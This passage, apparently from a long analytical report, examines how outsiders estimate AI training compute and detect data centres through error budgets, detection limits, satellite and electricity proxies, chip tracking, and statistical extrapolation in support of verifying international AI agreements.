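Developers inside larger companies raise a similar problem because they have only part of the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 46% of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025 (90% interval 32–67%) and that Meta's AI lab had 52% of Meta's (33–81%). Meta uses much of the rest of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. The estimates rely heavily on guesswork. For Google, one input is its finance chief's statement that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. However, that half also includes some use of DeepMind's models.

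A training run may use only a fraction of a cluster's chips, even if the cluster was built for training. Meta said in late 2024 that it would use a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. If Behemoth was trained on that cluster, an analyst who assumed the run used every chip would have overestimated its compute by a factor of about three.

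The opposite error occurs when a developer trains a model at a site the analyst hasn't counted. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, so an estimate based on xAI's own sites would have missed the run. In September 2026, Epoch AI's site database covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites.

A single run can also use several sites at once, as Google's training of Gemini Ultra did in 2023. The sites exchange updates over long-distance links, so evidence from one site covers only that site's share of the work. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites, because one site can generate answers while another updates the model.

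Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and that an Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had the equivalent of about 200,000. If Anthropic used all of both sites to train one model, an analyst who looked only at Indiana would miss about 30% of the model's compute. An analyst who knew about both sites but assumed they hosted separate runs would get the total right but wrongly report two smaller models instead of one large one.

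### An illustrative error budget

An error budget shows the spread of each factor and how much each one contributes to the uncertainty of the result. The spreads below are illustrative judgments, given as standard deviations in log10 units. They apply to a site where the analyst has good evidence that a large training run took place.

The spread of 0.11 for IT power corresponds to Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 at the 80% level. The spread of 0.15 for chip type is about the error from misjudging the chips' age by one year when compute per megawatt rises 40% a year, as it has at the record sites. Epoch AI assumes 26% a year for planned systems, which would give 0.10. The spread of 0.09 for utilization comes from treating 30–50% as an 80% interval. The spread of 0.24 for the training share corresponds to a factor of 2 either way, such as 20–80% around a central value of 40%.

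The analyst chooses a period, such as six months. The training share then reflects both how many of the chips the run used and how much of that period it used them for, so the run's length is not a separate input.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

sqrt(0.11^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.24^2) ≈ 0.32

Multiplying by 1.28 gives the half-width of an 80% interval, about 0.41, which is a factor of 2.5 either way.

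A hypothetical site with 200 MW of IT power and GB200 chips would have about 242,000 H100-equivalents. Over 180 days, at 40% utilization and a 40% training share, it would contribute about 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP to a training run, with an 80% interval of 2.3 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27.

| Factor | Spread (log10) | 80% factor from this error alone | 80% factor for the estimate if this were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
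| IT power | 0.11 | 1.38 | 2.40 |
| Chip type | 0.15 | 1.56 | 2.28 |
| Utilization | 0.09 | 1.30 | 2.45 |
| Training share | 0.24 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| All four | 0.32 | 2.55 | |

A perfect satellite estimate of IT power would narrow the overall uncertainty factor only from 2.55 to 2.40. In the example, the interval would become 2.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27, which is unlikely to change any conclusion. The training share accounts for 57% of the total variance and IT power for only 12%. A reliable account of which jobs ran at the site, or a power trace that separated training from inference, would therefore narrow the estimate more than better images would.

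The error budget probably understates the uncertainty for a run that consists mainly of reinforcement learning. If Denain and Wu's wider range of 5–20% utilization is an 80% interval, the spread for utilization rises from 0.09 to 0.23, and the overall uncertainty factor rises from 2.5 to about 3.1. With the 1–10% range in their appendix, the overall factor would be more than 4.

The budget also depends on knowing that the run took place at the site. Without that evidence, the training share could be zero, and a range expressed as a factor either way can't include zero. The upper end of the interval is also slightly too high, because a share can't exceed 100%, yet with a central value of 40%, about 5% of the assumed distribution lies above 100%.

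### When several sites share an error

Suppose an analyst adds up equal estimates for ten sites, each with the same spreads as above. If all the errors in these estimates were independent, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4.

If the analyst assumes that all ten sites use the same type of chip, and any mistake about the chip affects them all equally, the factor for the total rises to about 1.7. With a hundred sites it would still be 1.6, compared with 1.1 if the errors were independent. If the analyst also applies one company's training share to all ten sites, the factor reaches 2.3, almost as large as for a single site.

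A simulation should draw each shared error only once per round, as with totals for several runs. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 rounds, using the same utilization and chip-hour price for every model within a round, because they reasoned that both depend more on the market and the period than on the model.

Shared errors affect comparisons between sites less than they affect the individual estimates. If two sites contain the same type of chip and the analyst has misidentified it, both estimates are wrong by the same factor, so their ratio is still right. An analyst may therefore be able to tell which site has more capacity even when neither absolute figure is reliable.

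### Combining proxies for the same run

If a developer releases the model, analysts can compare the estimate from the site with one from benchmark scores or from the model's apparent size. The usual way to combine independent estimates is to average their logarithms, giving each estimate a weight of 1/s^2, where s is its spread. The combined spread is

s = 1 / sqrt(1/s1^2 + 1/s2^2)

Suppose the site in the example gives 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP with a spread of 0.32, and benchmark scores give 2.0 × 10^26 with a spread of 0.40. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3, which is well within their errors. The combined estimate is 3.9 × 10^26, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^26 to 8.2 × 10^26, or a factor of 2.1 either way. Adding the benchmark scores improves the site estimate more than a perfect satellite image would, because the scores don't depend on how much of a building's capacity goes to training.

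The formula fails when the estimates share an assumption. Suppose an analyst estimates IT power at the example site from cooling units and again from an electricity meter, then converts both figures to training compute using the same assumed chips, utilization and training share. The two compute estimates should agree to within about 40% even if the true training share is 8% and both are five times too high. Their agreement confirms only the IT power, which isn't the main source of error.

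News reports can also look independent when they share a source. Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times both give $8.95 billion for Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, but both took the figure from the prospectus, so an analyst should count it once.

Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 agree more convincingly. Converting the power that OpenAI disclosed into chips gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and dividing its reported cloud spending by the price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million. A single mistake is unlikely to explain the match, because electrical power and rental prices have little to do with each other. If the estimates are independent, combining them gives about 1.7 million, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI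 prefers the power figures because the spending method has to turn yearly totals into a rate on one date.

The match supports the estimate of OpenAI's capacity but is not evidence of how much of that capacity went into any one model. The chain gave 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, and the blogger tmychow's ratio of ten times GPT-4's compute gives 2.1 × 10^26. These figures may be close by luck, since Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 extends a factor of 31 above and below its estimate.

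When two estimates differ by more than their errors allow, averaging them hides the disagreement. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, or calculated its costs differently. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

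Compute prices are unstable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 and suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for Colossus. An analyst who estimated Anthropic's capacity from its 2026 spending at 2025 prices would get too high a figure. Comparing that figure with an estimate based on the same sites' power would help reveal the error.

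## The smallest run each proxy can register

An analyst has to find a site before estimating its compute. Open research can probably identify data centers of about 10 MW or more, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A training run at a site a tenth that size could still reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than ten months.

### Currie's detection limit

Scientists used the term "detection limit" inconsistently until the chemist Lloyd Currie proposed a definition in a 1968 paper on measuring radioactivity. He applied eight published definitions to one simple measurement and got limits that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of the paper by NIST, the US standards institute where he worked.

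Currie defined the critical level as the lowest reading that counts as a detection, and the detection limit as the true size a source needs to produce such a reading reliably. Both depend on the error rates the analyst accepts, usually 5% for false alarms (reporting a source that isn't there) and 5% for misses (overlooking a real one).

Suppose the background varies around a well-known average with a standard deviation of σ. With no source present, only 5% of readings will be more than 1.645σ above the average, so that is the critical level. A source of exactly that size would escape detection half the time, because its readings scatter equally above and below its true size. To produce a detection 95% of the time, it has to be larger by another 1.645σ:

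detection limit = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

In an invented example, an analyst monitors the electricity load of a district with no known data center. After the analyst allows for weather and season, the load varies with a standard deviation of 3 MW. The critical level is 4.9 MW above normal and the detection limit is about 10 MW. A new 5 MW site would push the load above the critical level about half the time, and a 1 MW site would do so about 10% of the time, compared with about 5% with no new site.

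A reading below the critical level doesn't rule out a data center in the district. If the load is 2 MW above normal, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that any new site uses less than about 7 MW.

Measuring a site takes a stronger signal than detecting it. For a measurement with a standard error of 10%, Currie's rule requires a source of 10σ, or 30 MW in the example. At 10 MW, the standard error would be 30%.

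The 10 MW limit also assumes that the analyst knows the normal load well and watches only one district. With a single earlier reading for comparison, the detection limit rises to 4.65σ, or 14 MW, because the earlier reading has its own error. An analyst who searches 1,000 districts with a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 50 false alarms, and reducing that to one also raises the limit to about 14 MW. Averaging nine independent readings would lower the limit from 10 MW to 3.3 MW, but averaging will not remove a lasting change such as a new factory.

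### What a building shows at each size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well outsiders trying to enforce an international agreement on AI could find data centers of different sizes. They count about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the 1.13 kW that Newkirk and colleagues' measurements imply. The building statistics come from a 2018 US government survey.

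| Site | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Small air-conditioning units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

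Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a row of large ones would stand out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

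The statistics support the argument for the two smaller sizes better than the one for 10 MW. Even if only 3% of smaller buildings have a cooling tower, that is 30,000 out of every million. An analyst would have to judge the size and arrangement of the towers, which the survey percentages do not describe.

A 10 MW site also doesn't need cooling towers, because it can use air-cooled chillers, as the Stargate data center in Abilene does. Johnson Controls rates one of its large models at up to 3.5 MW, so three could cool the site. Three chillers that large would still be unusual on a 2,000-square-meter building, but an analyst looking for towers would miss them.

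Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site not far above 10 MW, with 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW of IT power. Satellite images show cooling equipment on three finished buildings and 17 more units on the roof of a fourth, still under construction. Images can therefore reveal the equipment at this scale once an analyst has the address. But a campus with several new buildings attracts more attention than a single building with the same power, so this example is weak evidence of how easily a search would find a single building.

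Searches that start from public sources seem to miss many sites well above 10 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

Electricity records have a similar problem, because factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines can have the same high, steady load day and night as a data center, though most commercial buildings don't. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A load of 0.1 MW also resembles that of ordinary businesses,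 and the United States alone has millions of those.

Someone with both images and electricity records could narrow the search, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual load. But utilities would have to share their records, and the records would not cover a site that generates its own power.

### Clymer's classifier

The best evidence for a limit near 10 MW is a test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which Koopmanschap and Barten cite in their analysis of satellite surveillance. The classifier found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

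Four sites are too few to show that the method fails below 10 MW. A classifier that detects half of such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites. Ten successes out of ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true detection rate is above 74%. Establishing the 95% rate in Currie's definition would take 59 successes in a row.

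They don't give a false-alarm rate either, and a nationwide search depends on it. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings, of which 100 are data centers above 10 MW, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if it flagged all 100 data centers, investigators would have to check about 10,100 buildings to find them.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open study. The study suggests that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't be. Intelligence agencies may have better images, confidential records or informants. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

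### From a site to a run

The hardware-based compute estimate uses a site's size to calculate the largest training run the site could carry out. The table assumes that every chip works on one model at 40% utilization and uses the H100's 16-bit peak speed.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 days | 29 days |
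| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 293 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 4.9 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5 years | 50 years |

A 1 MW site, which could look like a hospital or a supermarket from above, can therefore reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in just under 10 months, or about 11 months at the 35% utilization of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. A container with 100 H100s would reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about a month.

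Some proposed treaties set much lower limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approve and monitor those above 10^22. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. A site with 1,000 H100s could carry out either run in four to five months.

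The proposal would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to keep them in a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would be exempt but could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so some runs that need the coalition's approval could take place on hardware it does not monitor. The ban is harder to evade this way, because the same cluster would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

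Other proposals limit a site's speed as well as the size of a run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10^17 FLOP/s and ban anything above 10^19. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets those levels at 10^18 and 10^20. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the two licensing thresholds correspond to about 100 and 1,000 chips, and the bans to about 10,000 and 100,000. Satellite images might therefore help enforce the bans but would be little use for finding unlicensed sites just above the licensing thresholds.

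### Why a limit on power does not limit total compute

An upper bound on a hidden run's total compute depends on its maximum duration as well as its maximum power. If a search could find every site above 10 MW, an undiscovered site could draw at most 10 MW, but it could run for as long as its operator wanted. A 5 MW site with 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.2 × 10^25 in a year.

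The ceiling also rises as chips improve. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW of IT power would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 in 2028, raising the largest 90-day run from 2.6 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The projection may be optimistic, but even a smaller improvement would allow a larger run under the same power limit.

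Several small sites could also work on the same model. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have the same total speed as one with 10,000, although slower links between them would reduce utilization. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a 5,000-chip cluster that could join others in a large run, and warns that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centers.

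Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wrote the proposal with the 16-chip limit. MIRI later found that this limit would still allow training spread over many small clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) proposes also limiting each unregistered cluster's total memory. MIRI estimates with a simulator that this would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many clusters. These figures are tentative because the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs that nobody has attempted.

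Better training methods reduce the size of the site needed to reach a given capability. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 90 days would take 1,000 for the same 90 days about 15 months later. At the top of their range, fiftyfold a year, that reduction would take seven months. Even if the detection limit in megawatts stayed the same, the run would then be too small to detect.

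### Small runs inside large sites

A run can also go undetected at a known site. Suppose an operator declares 100 MW of IT power and an analyst checks the figure by counting cooling units. With the error budget's spread of 0.11 for IT power, the 3.29σ rule gives a factor of 2.3, so the analyst could reliably detect undeclared capacity only if the true figure were at least 230 MW. The extra 130 MW could power more than 100,000 H100s.

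An electricity meter could detect much smaller runs if the operator's normal load were predictable. If that load had a standard deviation of 3% at a 100 MW site, the detection limit would again be about 10 MW. To find a smaller run, an inspector might look for the regular cycle in power use that synchronized training produces. But 100 H100s draw about 113 kW, and a 30% drop while they communicate would change the site's load by only 34 kW, or about one part in 3,000. Kimpson and colleagues' simulations do not cover such a small signal.

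We can't set a detection limit for thermal images until someone calibrates them against known loads. Benchmark scores also have a smallest run they can register, which is about 10^24 FLOP for most models on GPQA Diamond.

### Chip records, inspections and whistleblowers

Proposals for verifying AI treaties generally don't rely on satellites alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them. The others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work, any of which could lead investigators to a site that looks ordinary from outside.

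*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than hoping to discover secret data centers. Only a few companies could supply a hidden site, even indirectly. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A register of individual chips works the same way for an owner with 100 chips as for one with 100,000.

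Such a register would be less useful for chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace only about three-quarters of existing frontier chips to an owner, and knowing the owner doesn't reveal where the chips are. Diverting 100 chips during shipping is easier than diverting 10,000, so even chip tracking still depends partly on site size.

An inspector on site can count chips in a container as reliably as in a large hall, but deciding which sites to visit is difficult. By Pilz and Heim's estimates, a program that visited 300 sites a year could cover a large share of data centers above 10 MW, but as little as 1% of those above 0.1 MW. Covering small sites therefore requires either far more inspections or good leads.

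Whistleblowers could supply those leads, but a small site has fewer potential whistleblowers. If each person who knows about an illegal project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is 87% with 100 people and 18% with ten. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they remain. Their study also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their optimism about verification does not extend to a single container.

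Dividing a large run among many small sites may make each site harder to detect, but it also creates more opportunities for someone to reveal the run. MIRI argues that a hidden network large enough to train a frontier model would need tens of thousands of small clusters, with technicians visiting each one. That argument is weaker for a smaller run that fits on one inconspicuous site.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends combining methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. If three methods each missed half of all hidden sites and their errors were independent, together they would miss one in eight. But satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers all become less effective as sites get smaller, so they will tend to miss the same sites, and in the worst case the three together would still miss half.

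## Estimating the compute below the detection limit

An analyst can include a training run that was too small for a proxy to detect in a calibration, as a censored observation, if other records show that the run took place. Estimating total compute is harder because the analyst usually doesn't know how many runs or sites went undetected.

### Runs without a reading

Suppose a proxy's expected signal is proportional to compute, so the true slope on a logarithmic scale is 1. Suppose also that single readings are typically off by a factor of 2, and that the analyst records only those above the critical level.

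Among runs with an expected signal of half the critical level, only the 16% with unusually strong readings register, at an average of 1.4 times that level. Among runs with an expected signal of twice the critical level, 84% register, at an average of 2.4 times. The expected signal is four times as strong for the larger runs, but their recorded average is only 1.7 times as high. If the analyst drops the runs that don't register and fits a line to the rest, its slope will be 0.38. An analyst who used that line to estimate compute would take a signal ten times as strong to mean about 400 times as much compute.

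The silent readings can't be set to zero on a logarithmic scale, and if analysts substitute a small number instead, the slope depends on which number they choose. In this example, substituting a tenth of the critical level gives a slope of 1.6, and substituting a thousandth gives 3.9.

The standard solution, which economists call a Tobit model, uses what the analyst does know about each silent run, namely that its reading was below the critical level. The analyst looks for the line that makes the whole set of results most probable. A run with a reading contributes the probability density of that reading. A silent run contributes

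Φ((log xc − m)/s)

where xc is the critical level, m is the logarithm of the signal that the line predicts for the run, s is the scatter, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. A small silent run hardly affects the fit, because the line already predicts a weak signal. A large silent run pulls the line down.

Dropping unseen sites or counting them as zero gives the same total, which is too low. Because the unseen sites are small, dropping them makes the average site size too high, while counting them as zero makes it too low.

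In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled a worldwide inventory of 9,946 data centers and found public evidence specific enough to confirm AI use for only 181. They classed the others as unresolved rather than assuming they did no AI work, then used features such as power capacity and cooling to identify probable AI sites among them, giving borderline cases partial weight. They estimate that AI data centers used 57.2 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, with a range of 54.8 to 59.1. That narrow range covers assumptions about power and load, but not uncertainty about which sites do AI work.

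### Extrapolating from large sites to small ones

If the number of sites rises in a regular pattern as size falls, an analyst can extend the pattern below the detection limit. Analysts usually assume a power law, in which the number of sites larger than x is proportional to x^-a. With a = 1, there are ten times as many sites above 1 MW as above 10 MW.

To get capacity, the analyst multiplies the number of sites of each size by that size and adds up the results. For sites between 0.1 and 1,000 MW, the share of capacity below 10 MW is

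(10^(1−a) − 0.1^(1−a)) / (1,000^(1−a) − 0.1^(1−a))

With a = 0.7, the share of capacity below 10 MW is (2.00 − 0.50)/(7.94 − 0.50), or 20%. At a = 1 the formula gives zero divided by zero, so logarithms replace the powers. Each tenfold range of sizes then has the same total capacity, and two of the four ranges lie below 10 MW, so half the capacity does too.

| Exponent a | Share of sites below 10 MW | Share of capacity below 10 MW | Capacity below 10 MW for each GW above it |
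|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96% | 20% | 0.25 GW |
| 1.0 | 99% | 50% | 1 GW |
| 1.3 | 99.7% | 80% | 4 GW |

The hidden capacity is 16 times as large in the last row as in the first, so the method is useful only if the exponent is known precisely. Data on large sites alone can't give that precision. Even with a complete list of 100 sites between 10 and 1,000 MW and a true exponent of 1, the 95% interval for the estimated exponent would run from about 0.78 to 1.22. The share of capacity below 10 MW could then be anywhere from 27% to 73%. This calculation also assumes the pattern continues below 10 MW, where the list has no data.

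Real lists are worse because they are incomplete. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. The standard estimator applied to the five largest (473 to 1,037 MW) gives an exponent of about 1.7 and puts 96% of capacity below 10 MW. The 96 sites average 157 MW. If the list were complete between 10 and 1,000 MW, that average would imply an exponent of about 0.2 and put less than 3% of capacity below 10 MW.

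Neither result is credible. Five sites are too few for a precise estimate, and the standard error is about 0.9. The estimate from all 96 is biased because Epoch AI chooses sites mainly by computing capacity, so its list omits many mid-sized sites and makes small sites look rarer than they are.

Counts that include small sites are more informative. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated the number of data centers of all kinds worldwide, with 70% intervals:

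| Power capacity | Number of data centers | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 17,300 |
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 670 |
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 | 157 |

The midpoints give an exponent of 0.71 between 0.1 and 10 MW and 0.63 between 10 and 100 MW. With an exponent of 0.7, about 20% of capacity is below 10 MW. Combining opposite ends of the first two intervals gives exponents from 0.44 to 0.98, and the share of capacity below 10 MW then ranges from 7% to 47%.

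The industry's electricity use provides a rough check. With an exponent of 0.71, sites between 0.1 and 10 MW would have about 12 GW of capacity. If they used 60–80% of it, which Epoch AI considers typical of AI data centers, they would draw 7 to 10 GW, or about a fifth of the 45 GW that Pilz and Heim estimate for the whole industry.

AI chips are probably more concentrated in large sites than other servers are, so 20% may be too high for AI. Xie and colleagues project that 391 AI-oriented sites, 4% of their inventory, will have 29% of its power capacity by 2030. The average AI site would then have about ten times the capacity of the average other site. But part of this difference comes from how they found the sites, because their method uses power capacity to identify AI sites and large projects attract more publicity.

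Estimated sizes can also distort the exponent. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses a model based largely on floor area to estimate missing power capacities for large American sites. Such estimates usually vary less than the true values, so they understate the number of very large and very small sites. An analyst should fit the exponent to the sites with reported power and treat the others as uncertain.

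According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), colocation data centers, which rent space to several companies, typically range from 500 kW to 20 MW. A detection limit near 10 MW therefore falls in the middle of an ordinary commercial size range, and the operators of most sites below it have no reason to hide them.

### Subtracting listed sites from the world total

Counting chips when manufacturers sell them removes the need to detect small sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a world total based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Subtracting the capacity of listed data centers from that total leaves the capacity at all other sites.

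Epoch AI estimated that its site database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That leaves 54% uncovered, with an interval of 21% to 70%. Much of the uncovered capacity is probably in large sites that Epoch AI has not researched or has chosen to leave out. For example, the database mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024. If 20% of all AI capacity is at sites below 10 MW, those sites account for only about 37% of the uncovered capacity.

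Epoch AI's coverage estimate also limits the exponent in the power law. Even at the low end of its interval, listed sites hold 30% of capacity, and nearly all of them are larger than 10 MW. Sites below 10 MW can therefore hold at most about 70%, which requires an exponent below about 1.2. An exponent of 1.3 would put 80% of capacity there. The limit is approximate because the power law describes megawatts and the coverage estimate describes computing capacity, but it rules out the most extreme extrapolations.

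In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that Epoch AI had identified the sites of 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, much lower than the 44% Epoch AI reported by September 2026. Ordinary estimation error is unlikely to explain the difference, since 15% is well outside the interval around the later estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2025 editions of Epoch AI's databases, so their figure probably describes an early stage of the project.

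Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world total tripled in 2025. Raising coverage from 15% to 44% therefore required listed capacity to grow nearly three times as much as a total that was itself growing. Most of the newly listed capacity was at sites that outsiders could find once they looked, so the 85% missing from the earlier count did not measure hidden compute.

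### Chips without a known owner

Ownership records cover more of the total than site records do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a specific company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

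Most of the "other" owners are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks dozens of neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia compute it can't assign to a named owner. Nvidia also earned 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from projects that governments outside the United States support. Tesla alone disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They use this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization would perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, six times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

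The bound may also be too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, and most of those chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies. The bound also doesn't cover a company that uses chips it openly owns at an undeclared site.

Subtraction can magnify relative errors. If 20.2 million and 15.7 million each had an independent error of 10%, the difference would be 4.5 million plus or minus 2.6 million, or 57%. The actual error may be smaller, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* derives owners' holdings from the same sales estimates as the world total. If Epoch AI had overestimated all chip sales by 10% but knew each owner's share exactly, the remainder would be only 10% too high.

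Ownership records also can't show who uses the chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.8 to 4.8 million):

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |

Ownership records already list the last group of chips under other companies, such as Oracle, so adding China's 2.8 million to the other owners' holdings would count that group twice.

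New evidence can quickly change estimates of smuggled compute. ChinaTalk put the 2025 figure at 240,000 H100-equivalents, then raised it to 312,000 after prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting Nvidia servers to China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, starting from the work that Chinese AI companies do. It estimates that this work requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that 20% of the whole fleet is active at any time. Its plausible range for that share is 10% to 30%, which would give totals of 5.6 million to 1.9 million. The two estimates agree closely, but the second depends so much on this one assumption that it adds little confidence.

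### Comparing independent lists

Ecologists estimate a fish population by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of data centers. If the lists contain n1 and n2 sites, with m sites on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one analyst finds 60 sites in satellite images, another finds 50 in permit records, and 30 sites are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50/30 = 100. Together the lists contain 80 different sites, so about 20 are missing from both.

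The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a site more likely to appear on the other. This assumption fails because large data centers are more likely than small ones to appear on both lists, since they have conspicuous cooling equipment, large permits and press coverage. In the next example, each list includes 90% of large sites and 10% of small ones.

| | True number | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
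|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Small sites | 400 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 400 |
| All sites together | 500 | 130 | 130 | 85 | 199 |

The combined estimate is 199 sites, but there are 500. The lists contain 175 different sites, so the analyst would conclude that only 24 are missing when 325 are. The overlap comes almost entirely from large sites, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

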